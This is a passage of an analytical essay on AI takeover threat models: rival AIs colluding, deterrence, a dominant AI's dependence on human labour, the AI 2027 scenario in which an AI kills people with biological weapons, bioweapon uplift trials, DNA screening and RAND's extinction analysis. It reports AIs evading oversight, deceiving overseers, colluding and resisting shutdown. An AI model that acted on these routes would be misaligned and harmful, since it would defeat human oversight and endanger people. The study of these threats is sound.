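Christiano thought conflict with other AIs was the most likely reason for an AI to kill humanity after a takeover. Moving a few days faster hardly affects how much an AI can eventually obtain, but it might decide a war. An AI at war might therefore seize land, power and food supplies that people need to live. This reason disappears once a single AI has stopped all the others, although people could still die in the struggle beforehand. Soares expects that struggle to be short because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

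The danger of pollution from rapid growth should also lessen without a race. MIRI describes an AI that builds self-replicating machinery so fast that waste products and heat make the Earth uninhabitable within months, killing everyone as a side effect. Christiano guessed that keeping the planet liveable would delay such an AI by closer to a month than a year. That delay could make it lose the war if a rival were close behind, but it would lose almost nothing by waiting if it had no rival. An AI that placed no value on human life would still have no reason to accept even a day's delay.

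Other motives have nothing to do with rivals. Christiano's examples are an AI that wants to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre and one too impatient to delay expanding into space. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares expect harm to come from indifference more than from malice. They compare this to people destroying orangutans' forests for the land, even though most people wish orangutans well. This happens even though orangutans are not competing with humans for control of the world.

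### The race ending of AI 2027

AI 2027, a detailed scenario from April 2025, illustrates how an AI might behave once its rivals are gone. In its "race" ending, an American company keeps using an AI despite signs that its goals are wrong. That AI builds a successor, Agent-5, which wins the trust of the company and the government. By late 2027 Agent-5 might be able to launch a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it keeps working through existing institutions. During 2028 it takes on a growing role in the military and the economy.

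A Chinese AI with different goals recognises what Agent-5 is doing. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace agreement in which a new AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Governments believe Consensus-1 will serve the people of both countries, but it is a compromise between the two AIs' own goals. It now "has no rival". People enjoy cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and a generous income, and most conclude that the alignment problem has been solved.

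In the fictional scenario AI 2027, an AI called Consensus-1 waits unusually long before it acts against humans, because it is more certain to succeed once it has more power. In mid-2030, when its factories need the land where people live, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

AI 2027 is fiction, so it can't show that an AI would do any of these things. It presents its race ending as the one that seemed most plausible, then offers another in which humans stay in control. But the story helps distinguish a patient AI from a safe one. An AI that doesn't have to strike first can behave well for as long as good behaviour is useful, so a peaceful year under a dominant AI would be weak evidence about its goals. Consensus-1 kills people because they are in its way. By 2030 they have little prospect of building a rival, so Soares's argument about new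 superintelligences plays no visible part in the decision.

### Mistakes with no competitor to expose them

*Paths to failure* (O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues) describes accidents that could happen even with an AI that is aligned and under human control. A hacking operation might destroy far more of the world's networks than intended, or a misguided attempt to influence public opinion might start a nuclear war.

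If an AI has no rivals, its mistakes could spread further before anybody notices them. For example, a dominant AI might recommend one new variety of wheat for the whole world, and after five good harvests the variety might turn out to have no resistance to a common fungus. If several AIs had advised different countries, some farmers would have planted something else. Their harvests would have fed people in the affected countries and shown that the new variety was at fault.

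Competitors would not catch every error, since language models from different companies tend to make many of the same mistakes. A dominant AI could also create some variety itself by trying each policy in a few places first, since Bostrom's singleton can contain many independent groups. With no rival to outpace it, the AI could wait for the results. But the same AI would choose the trials and interpret the outcomes, so if it misunderstood what people value, it might record a disaster as a success. Independent scientists could correct it, unless the AI had restricted their research to prevent new AI projects.

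### Whether rival AIs would restrain one another

Many people expect a world with several powerful AIs to be safer because none of them could defeat all the others. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* lists this "balance of power" among the common objections to fears of an AI takeover. The engineer Eric Drexler also thinks that AIs with different goals could keep one another in check. If so, an AI that blocks its rivals removes one of the main protections against itself.

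A rival AI can protect against a dangerous plan only if it notices the plan, has some reason to oppose it, and is strong enough to stop it or make it not worth pursuing. Hoffman describes one way this could happen, in which AIs agree to punish any AI among them that seizes resources by force. The agreement fails if, before the others respond, an aggressor can seize enough resources to hold them all off. Defenders could discourage an attack by making their hardware useless to anyone who captured it. But conquest may tempt an AI more than it tempts a human ruler, because an AI can copy itself onto captured computers and use them as well as their former owner did.

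O'Connell and colleagues doubt that any such balance would last. Their "singleton attractor hypothesis" is that all AI systems eventually converge on a single set of goals. They argue that if AIs can improve themselves, power will shift towards whichever improves fastest. A stronger AI could learn any skill that a weaker one had, so it would gain nothing from cooperating. Before one AI won, a war might also destroy the infrastructure people depend on.

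The claim that the stronger AI would gain nothing is overstated, because two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything, if each concentrates on what it does relatively well. MIRI replies that this stops protecting the weaker party once the stronger one gains more by overpowering it than by trading. Humans stopped "trading" with horses after they invented the car. A balance between AIs may therefore last while they are roughly equal and fail once one is far ahead. Whether one gets that far ahead depends partly on how smooth AI progress will be, which is unresolved.

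Even rivals strong enough to restrain one another might still choose to collude. In AI 2027, the Chinese AI is the only one that understands what Agent-5 is doing, and it makes a deal instead of warning anybody. Commenters on Soares's essay disagreed about how likely this is. One said it was unclear why AIs should find it easier to cooperate with each other than with humans, since cooperation is difficult for any group whose members have different interests. Another pointed out that colonial powers constantly fought one another and still conquered the people they colonised.

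AIs might have one advantage over human governments in making such deals. AI 2027 imagines two AIs designing a common successor that is bound to obey their agreement, then gradually replacing themselves with it. If one of them broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight the successor in 30% of its own infrastructure as well as its original opponent. This makes betrayal risky without requiring trust. But it works only if both sides can reliably give the successor its goals and verify them, which AI 2027 says is impossible today.

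METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of AI agents had joined in one unsanctioned action during an evaluation at OpenAI. The incident is a reason not to rely on copies of an AI to police each other. It is much weaker evidence about rivals, because the agents came from a single developer and were working in the same evaluation. AIs from competing companies or hostile states might have different goals, and their owners would want them to report each other. O'Connell and colleagues count several systems that pursue the same goals as one AI. Running a dominant AI as thousands of copies therefore provides little protection.

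A rival AI's warning would also help only if someone was willing to act on it. In AI 2027, older, weaker AIs monitor an AI company's latest model and flag some of its statements as suspicious, but managers ignore the safety team's memos. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed giving individuals AIs that run on their own computers and are loyal to them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that in the scenario's race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Even if somebody did, an AI that blocked all rivals would presumably forbid any personal AI strong enough to threaten it.

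These doubts lower the estimate of how well rivals would restrain the first AI (e in the earlier risk formula), but they don't show that e is zero.

### Deterrence

People might try to deter a dominant AI by threatening to destroy something it needs. Such a threat can work even if it isn't enough to defeat the opponent, as nuclear deterrence does between unequal powers. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper on the race between states to build superintelligence, gives the example of the United States and China. The United States might eventually win an all-out war, but it isn't willing to risk losing a major city.

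On Bostrom's view, no threat of this kind could work against such an AI, because a singleton can prevent any threat to its existence. Katzke and Futerman reason similarly about states. They write that if other countries could still deter the owner of a superintelligence, the superintelligence would not have given that owner a decisive military advantage.

This is true largely because of how these writers define their terms, so it doesn't settle whether people could deter a particular AI. If an AI blocked its rivals while it still ran in a few vulnerable data centres, governments might be able to deter it until it spread to enough protected sites. But until then, the threat would give the AI a reason to disable the weapons or gain influence over the people who control them. If it did so secretly, the deterrent would fail before anyone knew.

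Deterrence also works only against an attacker that expects to be punished and cares about the punishment. It can't prevent an accident, and it does little against a disease whose origin nobody can trace or an AI whose goal doesn't require it to survive.

In his exchange with Soares, Christiano suggested a stranger reason for restraint, which would apply even to an AI with no rivals on Earth. If people somewhere else, or in another possible future, keep control of their AIs, they could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity and reward those that treat people kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a slight reason to be kind, which might be enough if it gave up almost nothing by being kind. Soares finds this type of argument implausible. Another commenter takes such arguments more seriously but wrote that it would be insane to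 depend on them.

### Dependence on human workers

At first, even an AI that nobody could threaten would need people. Its computers would run on electricity from power stations that humans operate, and its chips would eventually need replacing. If it killed the miners, engineers and lorry drivers who keep it supplied with power and chips, it would soon stop running. It would therefore have a strong reason to keep most of them alive, whatever else it wants.

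An AI's dependence on human workers restrains it only partly, even while that dependence lasts. It could kill millions of people whose work it didn't need and still keep the power stations running. It could also force or deceive the workers it did need. Its dependence would help people most if they could recognise a threat and collectively refuse to work, which is difficult under constant surveillance or if nearly everyone trusts the AI.

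The faster robots can replace people, the sooner this dependence would end. In AI 2027, factories directed by Agent-5 produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028, in an economy that could double in about a year without human help. AI 2027 compares this with today's human economy, which doubles roughly every twenty years, and with a modern car factory, which makes its own weight in cars in less than a year.

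How soon a robot economy could match the human one depends heavily on its doubling time. Suppose it starts at 1% of the size of the human economy, which stays the same size. If the robot economy doubles every year, it catches up in about six and a half years. At the human economy's usual growth rate, it would take more than 130 years. An AI could do without people before then, because it would need only enough robots to supply its own power, chips and repairs. But those robots would have to do every essential job, and a single missing skill in chip-making could keep the AI dependent on humans for longer.

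In the scenario, people lose their last plausible chance of keeping control around the end of 2027, more than two years before the killing begins. They still do much of the physical work then, but their politicians and generals already follow the AI's advice. An AI's dependence on people may therefore stop restraining it long before it can do without them.

*Resources for Chapter 5*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the hope that an AI might keep people as trading partners after it no longer needs them. It argues that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. Soares adds in his essay that horses still exist mostly because some people like having them around. If human labour became worthless, people's survival would likewise depend on whether the AI, or whoever commanded it, wanted them alive.

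### An obedient AI in the hands of a few people

An obedient AI would have the same abilities as one pursuing its own goals, but its owners would supply the motive for using them. Katzke and Futerman point out that a superintelligence able to defeat foreign armies would also give its controllers a decisive advantage over their own country. Those controllers might be one company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment. A successful coup would become far more likely, and democracy would survive only if the few people in control were competent and well-meaning.

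They assume that superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage, because people who want the United States to race assume this, and then work out what else would follow. If AI progress were more gradual and widely shared, the danger of a coup would be smaller. But when one AI has already stopped every other, whoever commands it has much the same advantage over everybody else.

Such a ruler would also need fewer followers. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to fire on a crowd or carry out orders badly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to them, and seize power without much human support. The spread of AI into armies and government offices could therefore remove a check on human rulers as well as on the AI.

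A human ruler who controls an obedient AI has motives that an indifferent AI lacks. He may hate a particular group, fear a rebellion or want revenge, and the AI would let him act on these feelings against millions of people. But he also needs food and clean air, and he probably has a family and supporters he wants to keep alive. Few people would want to rule an empty planet. An obedient singleton therefore seems more likely to commit mass murder or impose permanent oppression than to cause extinction, although a ruler could still start a catastrophe he could not stop.

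The people in charge may gradually lose power to their AI. O'Connell and colleagues describe a "takeover from within", in which rulers rely on their AI for more and more decisions until they are figureheads who do whatever it recommends. The government could then be acting on the AI's motives instead of human ones.

Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence should follow moral or constitutional principles that take priority over its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. This could stop a ruler from using the AI for a massacre. But the AI would have to judge which orders were legitimate, and an AI with bad judgement or hidden goals might refuse an order to shut down.

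## Biological weapons

An AI with no rivals and a reason to kill would still need a way to do it. Writers on AI risk usually name disease first, because a pathogen copies itself. A bomb or poison gas kills roughly in proportion to how much the attacker has, but an infectious disease can spread from a few people to millions without further action by the attacker.

Suppose ten people catch a disease and each infected person passes it on to two others. The number of new infections doubles with every round and passes ten million in the twentieth. An outbreak that began with a thousand people would reach that number only six rounds sooner. An attacker with a hundred times the resources therefore gains little except time, so an AI could use this method without an army.

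Unplanned epidemics have killed on this scale. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives an estimate that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs between 1519 and 1520. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, considers biological weapons the greatest concern because they are so destructive and hard to defend against.

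Successful biological attacks are very rare. The biosecurity researcher David Manheim told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the few who do seldom have the expertise and resources for a biological weapon. These limits protect against individuals much better than against a singleton AI, which might already have the expertise and resources. If it did, the main uncertainty would be its motive.

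### Five stages and their barriers

A biological attack has five stages. Someone chooses or designs a pathogen, obtains the materials, produces the pathogen in a laboratory and releases it, and then the disease has to spread. Some barriers are physical, such as failed experiments, and affect any attacker. Others depend on people who check, refuse or respond, and work only while those people can still refuse.

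| Stage | What stops an actor today | Would it stop a singleton? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Specialist knowledge, and AI models that refuse to help | Refusals would not. Lack of knowledge might, especially for a new pathogen |
| Materials | Suppliers who check orders and customers | Only if the people who run the checks could refuse it |
| Laboratory work | Scarce skill and equipment, and frequent failure | It would slow the work, but a singleton could keep trying |
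| Release | Technical difficulty and the fear of getting caught | The difficulty would remain, but the fear would largely go |
| Spread | Immunity, changes in people's behaviour and public health measures | Immunity and behaviour would still matter, but organised measures might fail |

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera explains why a series of barriers is more effective than any one of them. If an attack takes seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the attack has less than a 1% chance of succeeding. An AI that made one step certain to work would raise the chance only to about 1.6%.

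In that calculation, the attacker gets only one try at each step. With five independent tries at every step, the same attack would succeed about 80% of the time. Terrorists rarely get that many tries, because they run out of money or the police find them. Police would not threaten a singleton, and it would have no deadline if it had no competitors.

However, its attempts would not be fully independent, because anyone who misunderstands why an experiment failed is likely to fail again for the same reason. Repetition also helps less with the last two stages. Nobody can fully test how a disease spreads through the world without starting an epidemic.

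### A laboratory trial with novices

The best public evidence on AI and laboratory work comes from a randomised trial of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial measured uplift, which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with an AI's help than without it.

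The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks they could attend 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. They received training in safety and in using language models, but not in biology.

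The participants worked on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core steps were to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus that does not cause disease. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). This difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people perform worse. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, and succeeded about six days sooner. It also had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

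So few people finished that the main comparison could have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, they combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but they estimated an 85.5% chance of some benefit. In the same analysis, AI made success on the core sequence an estimated 1.32 times as likely, which would raise the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to about 9%.

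Forecasters and experts had expected AI to help more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the trial. The forecasts that Hong and colleagues cite were success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Both were much too high, so the forecasters had underestimated how hard the laboratory work was and overestimated how much AI would help.

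One explanation is that biology depends on practical skill that is hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. The models were also often wrong. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises a later analysis of the participants' transcripts by the non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, which also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice.

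Better models will give less wrong advice, which should lower part of the barrier, but the lack of hands-on experience will remain a problem until a person or machine gains it. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them have improved since the study.

### Better results on a computer

Results differ for work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the sets without AI, and novices with AI beat them on three. Only ten of the 57 participants worked on six of the eight sets, so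 the results may depend heavily on those few people.

AI models working alone often did better than novices with AI. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about why laboratory experiments fail, Hindustan Times reports that experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the novices had used older models. But Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with models from the time of their study, which suggests that the novices did not get the models to perform as well as they could.

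High scores on such questions had caused much of the concern that led to the Active Site trial. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the researchers who helped run the trial. Participants in the trial could use o3, among other models, and most still failed. Together, the two studies show that an AI can answer difficult questions about laboratory work without being able to get a beginner through it.

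Experts may benefit more than beginners because they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues mention recent demonstrations in which AI helped trained researchers work faster, but there is still little public evidence on experts, the people most likely to succeed. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, which summarises the same researcher's conclusions, says that trials measuring how much AI helps experts would be substantially harder to run and that researchers should begin piloting designs now.

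### Known weapons and novel ones

Before such trials exist, AI companies have to decide what protections a model needs. Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

CB-1 concerns weapons that people have made before and that have serious potential for catastrophic damage. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, create or obtain such a weapon and use it.

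CB-2, a threshold in Anthropic's policy, concerns novel weapons. Its earlier wording referred to helping moderately resourced teams that had expert support. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to the policy, gives the newer test: whether a model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, not a substantive change.

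Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities too. These decisions are partly precautionary, because the company applies the protections without proof that a novice could finish a weapon with the model's help. The Active Site trial doesn't contradict them, since it used older models, but it does show that a novice can fall far short of success even with help from a knowledgeable model.

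To decide whether a model reaches CB-2, Anthropic uses automated tests and tests in which people work with the model to assess whether it could replace or meaningfully accelerate expert researchers. An outside review by MCNAIR found that the decision on Claude Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on the human tests. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need. Its judgement on the earlier Mythos 5 had been much less clear than its judgements on previous models. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, although it thought that the model without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers.

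Specialised models may matter as much as general ones for designing something new. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the genome models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes, and that 16 of the designs became viruses that infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*. These viruses do not attack people, and killing bacteria in a laboratory is far easier than spreading through a population whose members have immune systems and can avoid one another. The result shows that AI can design a working virus, but not that it could predict how a human disease would behave.

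A singleton could be dangerous without reaching CB-2, because a known pathogen could be enough to cause a catastrophe. But CB-2 is more relevant to what an AI could do by itself, since it concerns whether the model could replace experts. Skill at hacking does not automatically bring this ability. Anthropic's 2026 models include some of the strongest at cyber tasks, and the company has placed none of those discussed here above CB-2. An AI could therefore hack well enough to stop rival projects and still be unable to design a new disease, though it might gain that ability if it kept improving itself to stay ahead.

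### When the AI does the work itself

Uplift compares people with AI to people without it, so it can be small either because the AI is of little use or because the people don't need it. Olvera notes that biological weapons have historically been the work of teams with decades of experience and institutional support. A government with such a team could be very dangerous even if AI gave it no uplift. A singleton with its own laboratories and staff would be much more like that government than like a novice with a chatbot.

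The trials are less reassuring than they look because a singleton would work under different conditions. Novices appear to have held the AI back in the computer tests, but a singleton would not have to rely on them. It could direct people who already had laboratory skills. It would also have years, while the participants had eight weeks.

An AI acting for itself would also not need a person to ask the right questions. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman tested a chatbot that added steps to a hypothetical attack without prompting. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said in an interview that SFist quotes. AI companies reply that such answers reflect public information and do not enable harm in the real world. Even if they are right, the episode suggests that an AI can do some of the planning itself.

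Other differences would instead put an AI at a disadvantage. Active Site gave its participants a working laboratory, a list of available materials and several pieces of the work already done, so they did not have to set up the laboratory or obtain the supplies. An AI with no laboratory and no one willing to work for it would do worse than the novices, however much it knew. If an AI controlled robots, its success would depend on how well they could do delicate work.

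Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project, obtaining materials for one, conducting unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous pathogen, or releasing one. This is some reassurance about current systems, but it is weaker evidence about a future AI with much greater access, because nobody has tested what a present-day AI could do with control of the world's laboratories.

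GovAI adds that researchers don't yet know whether trials overestimate or underestimate the effects of AI in the real world. The trials seem much more likely to underestimate the effects of a singleton that controls laboratories, because they leave out its freedom to choose skilled workers, repeat experiments and ignore the law. For an AI that only reports illegal projects to governments, as in the treaty Scher and colleagues proposed, the lack of a laboratory could be a real barrier unless the governments provide one.

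### Checks on DNA orders

Making a virus from its genetic sequence requires DNA, which laboratories often order from companies. Careful suppliers look for dangerous orders by checking who the customer is and comparing the requested DNA with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. For years, American suppliers did this voluntarily.

*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear and biological dangers, describes a stricter policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Researchers who receive federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious requests and keep records for at least eight years. New machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that an approved screening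 system has not authorised. Researchers who violate the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The US policy on synthetic DNA does not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University on two more gaps. The policy applies only in the United States, and it does not cover the many DNA-making machines laboratories already own.

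Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that foreign suppliers might adopt the American rules to keep their access to the American market. Many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, are not currently required to screen, according to *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, hope that more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030. Even then, up to a fifth of suppliers might not screen both.

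Screening technology also needs to improve. According to The Scientist, it works well on threats that resemble known ones, but less well on those that AI has redesigned.

A singleton could close most of these gaps for everyone but itself. It could require every supplier in the world to screen orders and could check the results itself, which would make attacks by terrorists much less likely. But if the AI is the highest authority, no supplier or official can enforce the rules against it, and its own orders are checked only as much as it allows. Screening still works as a barrier if governments keep that authority and the AI can't overrule or deceive the people who approve the orders.

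The refusals built into AI models have the same limitation. They already stop fewer people than their makers would like. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Today a refusal is meant to keep an attacker from using the AI as a tool, but a singleton's refusal would be part of its own motives, so it would protect people only if those motives were good.

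### Defending against an outbreak

Once a disease is spreading, people can detect it, isolate the sick, develop vaccines and treat patients. Gronvall, in 王's report, calls DNA screening only one measure among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which would also help against natural epidemics. AI could strengthen these defences. Hindustan Times reports that the United Kingdom has created an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines with AI. The lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

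A dominant AI with good aims might be the best defence against an outbreak, because it could notice one early and help design a treatment. If the same AI had caused the outbreak on purpose, people would have to fight the disease without their most capable tool. Their other tools might be weak, since an AI that blocks its rivals may forbid research that could produce a competitor, possibly including work on AI for designing vaccines. The dominant AI could also interfere with the reports and supplies that hospitals depend on.

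These organised defences could therefore fail just when people needed them. Some protection would not depend on any institution. Somebody who lives far from others is hard to infect, and people who hear that their neighbours are dying tend to stay at home. An AI that controlled the news might delay that reaction, but hiding the deaths of people's own relatives would be harder.

### How far an epidemic could go

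A disease can fail to work as its maker intended. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that there is more to releasing a deadly pathogen than putting its genetic material into cells. Even a virus that works in a laboratory may spread poorly between people, and it can change as it spreads. A singleton could study these problems for years, but it could not remove all uncertainty before a release.

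Epidemics also tend to run out of people to infect. A standard model gives the share of a population that eventually catches a disease, z, as the solution of

z = 1 − exp(−Rz),

where R is the number of people whom each infected person infects at the start. The model assumes that nobody is immune at first, that everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else, and that nobody changes their behaviour. As more people catch the disease, each infected person meets fewer who have not yet had it, until the outbreak dies out. The figures below apply this formula to a world of eight billion people.

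| People infected by each case at the start (R) | Share who ever catch the disease | People who never catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31% | 5.5 billion |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 billion |
| 3 | 94% | 480 million |
| 6 | 99.7% | 20 million |

Changes in behaviour can greatly reduce the number of infections. If R would otherwise be 2, cutting contacts by 40% from the start would lower it to 1.2 and reduce the share of people infected from 80% to 31%. If people halved their contacts, the outbreak would not grow.

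The model probably understates the number who escape, because it treats the world's population as evenly mixed. People on remote islands or in isolated settlements meet few outsiders, so even a very deadly disease might never reach them. On the other hand, the model covers only one outbreak. An AI determined to kill everyone could release another pathogen, and the surveillance it used to find hidden AI projects might help it find hidden survivors.

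By these numbers, a pandemic could be a catastrophe while falling far short of extinction. If R is 2, a disease that killed about one in every 640 people who caught it would cause ten million deaths, enough to meet Sotala's definition of a catastrophe. With the same R, even a disease that killed everyone who caught it would leave 1.6 billion people alive.

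## Nuclear, chemical and other routes to mass harm

A disease could kill billions of people and still miss those who live far from everybody else. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the American research institute RAND, examines whether an AI could overcome that obstacle. Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they set motive aside and asked only whether an AI could succeed if it tried to kill everyone.

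They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering, which here means deliberately heating the planet. Extinction is a far stricter threshold than Sotala's ten million deaths. Vermeer thinks even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, so an attack that left that many alive would not count as extinction.

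### Three attempts to kill everyone

Vermeer and his colleagues found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched every warhead in the world, the explosions, fallout and resulting cold would probably leave survivors. Fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

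The RAND team was less sure about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive, but Vermeer thinks a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The main difficulty would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. His article calls this a plausible extinction threat, but the report is more cautious. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario and could not rule it out.

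Using several pathogens helps an attacker less than simple multiplication suggests. If three diseases each independently killed 99% of people, only 8,000 of the world's eight billion people would survive all three. But the survivors of the first disease would include many people on remote islands, whose isolation would also protect them from the other two. An AI would have to find these people and kill them some other way.

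Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make all of Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" but is unclear about what an AI would contribute.

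This would be very hard to do in secret. The geoengineering plan would release 300 million tonnes over ten years, or 30 million tonnes a year. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported from air measurements that somebody was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, and other scientists later traced much of it to eastern China. The plan would release more than 2,000 times as much each year. Scientists would surely notice, but that would help only if somebody could close the factories. A singleton could let them publish their measurements while it continued the releases.

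An attacker could also combine methods. The RAND team suggests that a less deadly pathogen might be enough if nuclear weapons then hit the surviving population centres. A small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction could come long after the attack.

### What the AI would need

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction in any of these scenarios:

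- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical factories or the means of launching nuclear weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people, because it would still have to kill the survivors after society collapsed

He thinks the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, so a fault tree would join them with an AND gate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do that, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

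An AI that had blocked every rival despite resistance would already be good at most of those things. It would also have some of what Vermeer requires. Blocking rivals takes access to computer networks and control over chip-making, though not necessarily control over missiles or chemical plants. Secrecy would matter less, since the AI would only have to hide its plans from people who could stop it. But blocking rivals would not give the AI a reason to kill everyone or end its dependence on human workers.

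The first requirement may not always apply. Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that extinction was implausible unless somebody intended it, but that conclusion covers only their three scenarios. In MIRI's example, machinery multiplies until its waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable, which could happen even if killing people was not the AI's goal.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory criticised the study, arguing that conquerors seldom kill everybody in a territory and instead show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. For example, the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any method, over any length of time.

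The Rotterdam figure understates the force needed for conquest. The Dutch had already lost more than 2,000 soldiers in five days of fighting, and Germany had an army ready to occupy the country. But the general argument applies directly to a singleton, which has control from the start. The RAND team counted international monitoring and human resistance among the obstacles, and a singleton might already have removed both. It would also have no need to hurry, so it could end humanity by preventing births for about a century, without killing anyone.

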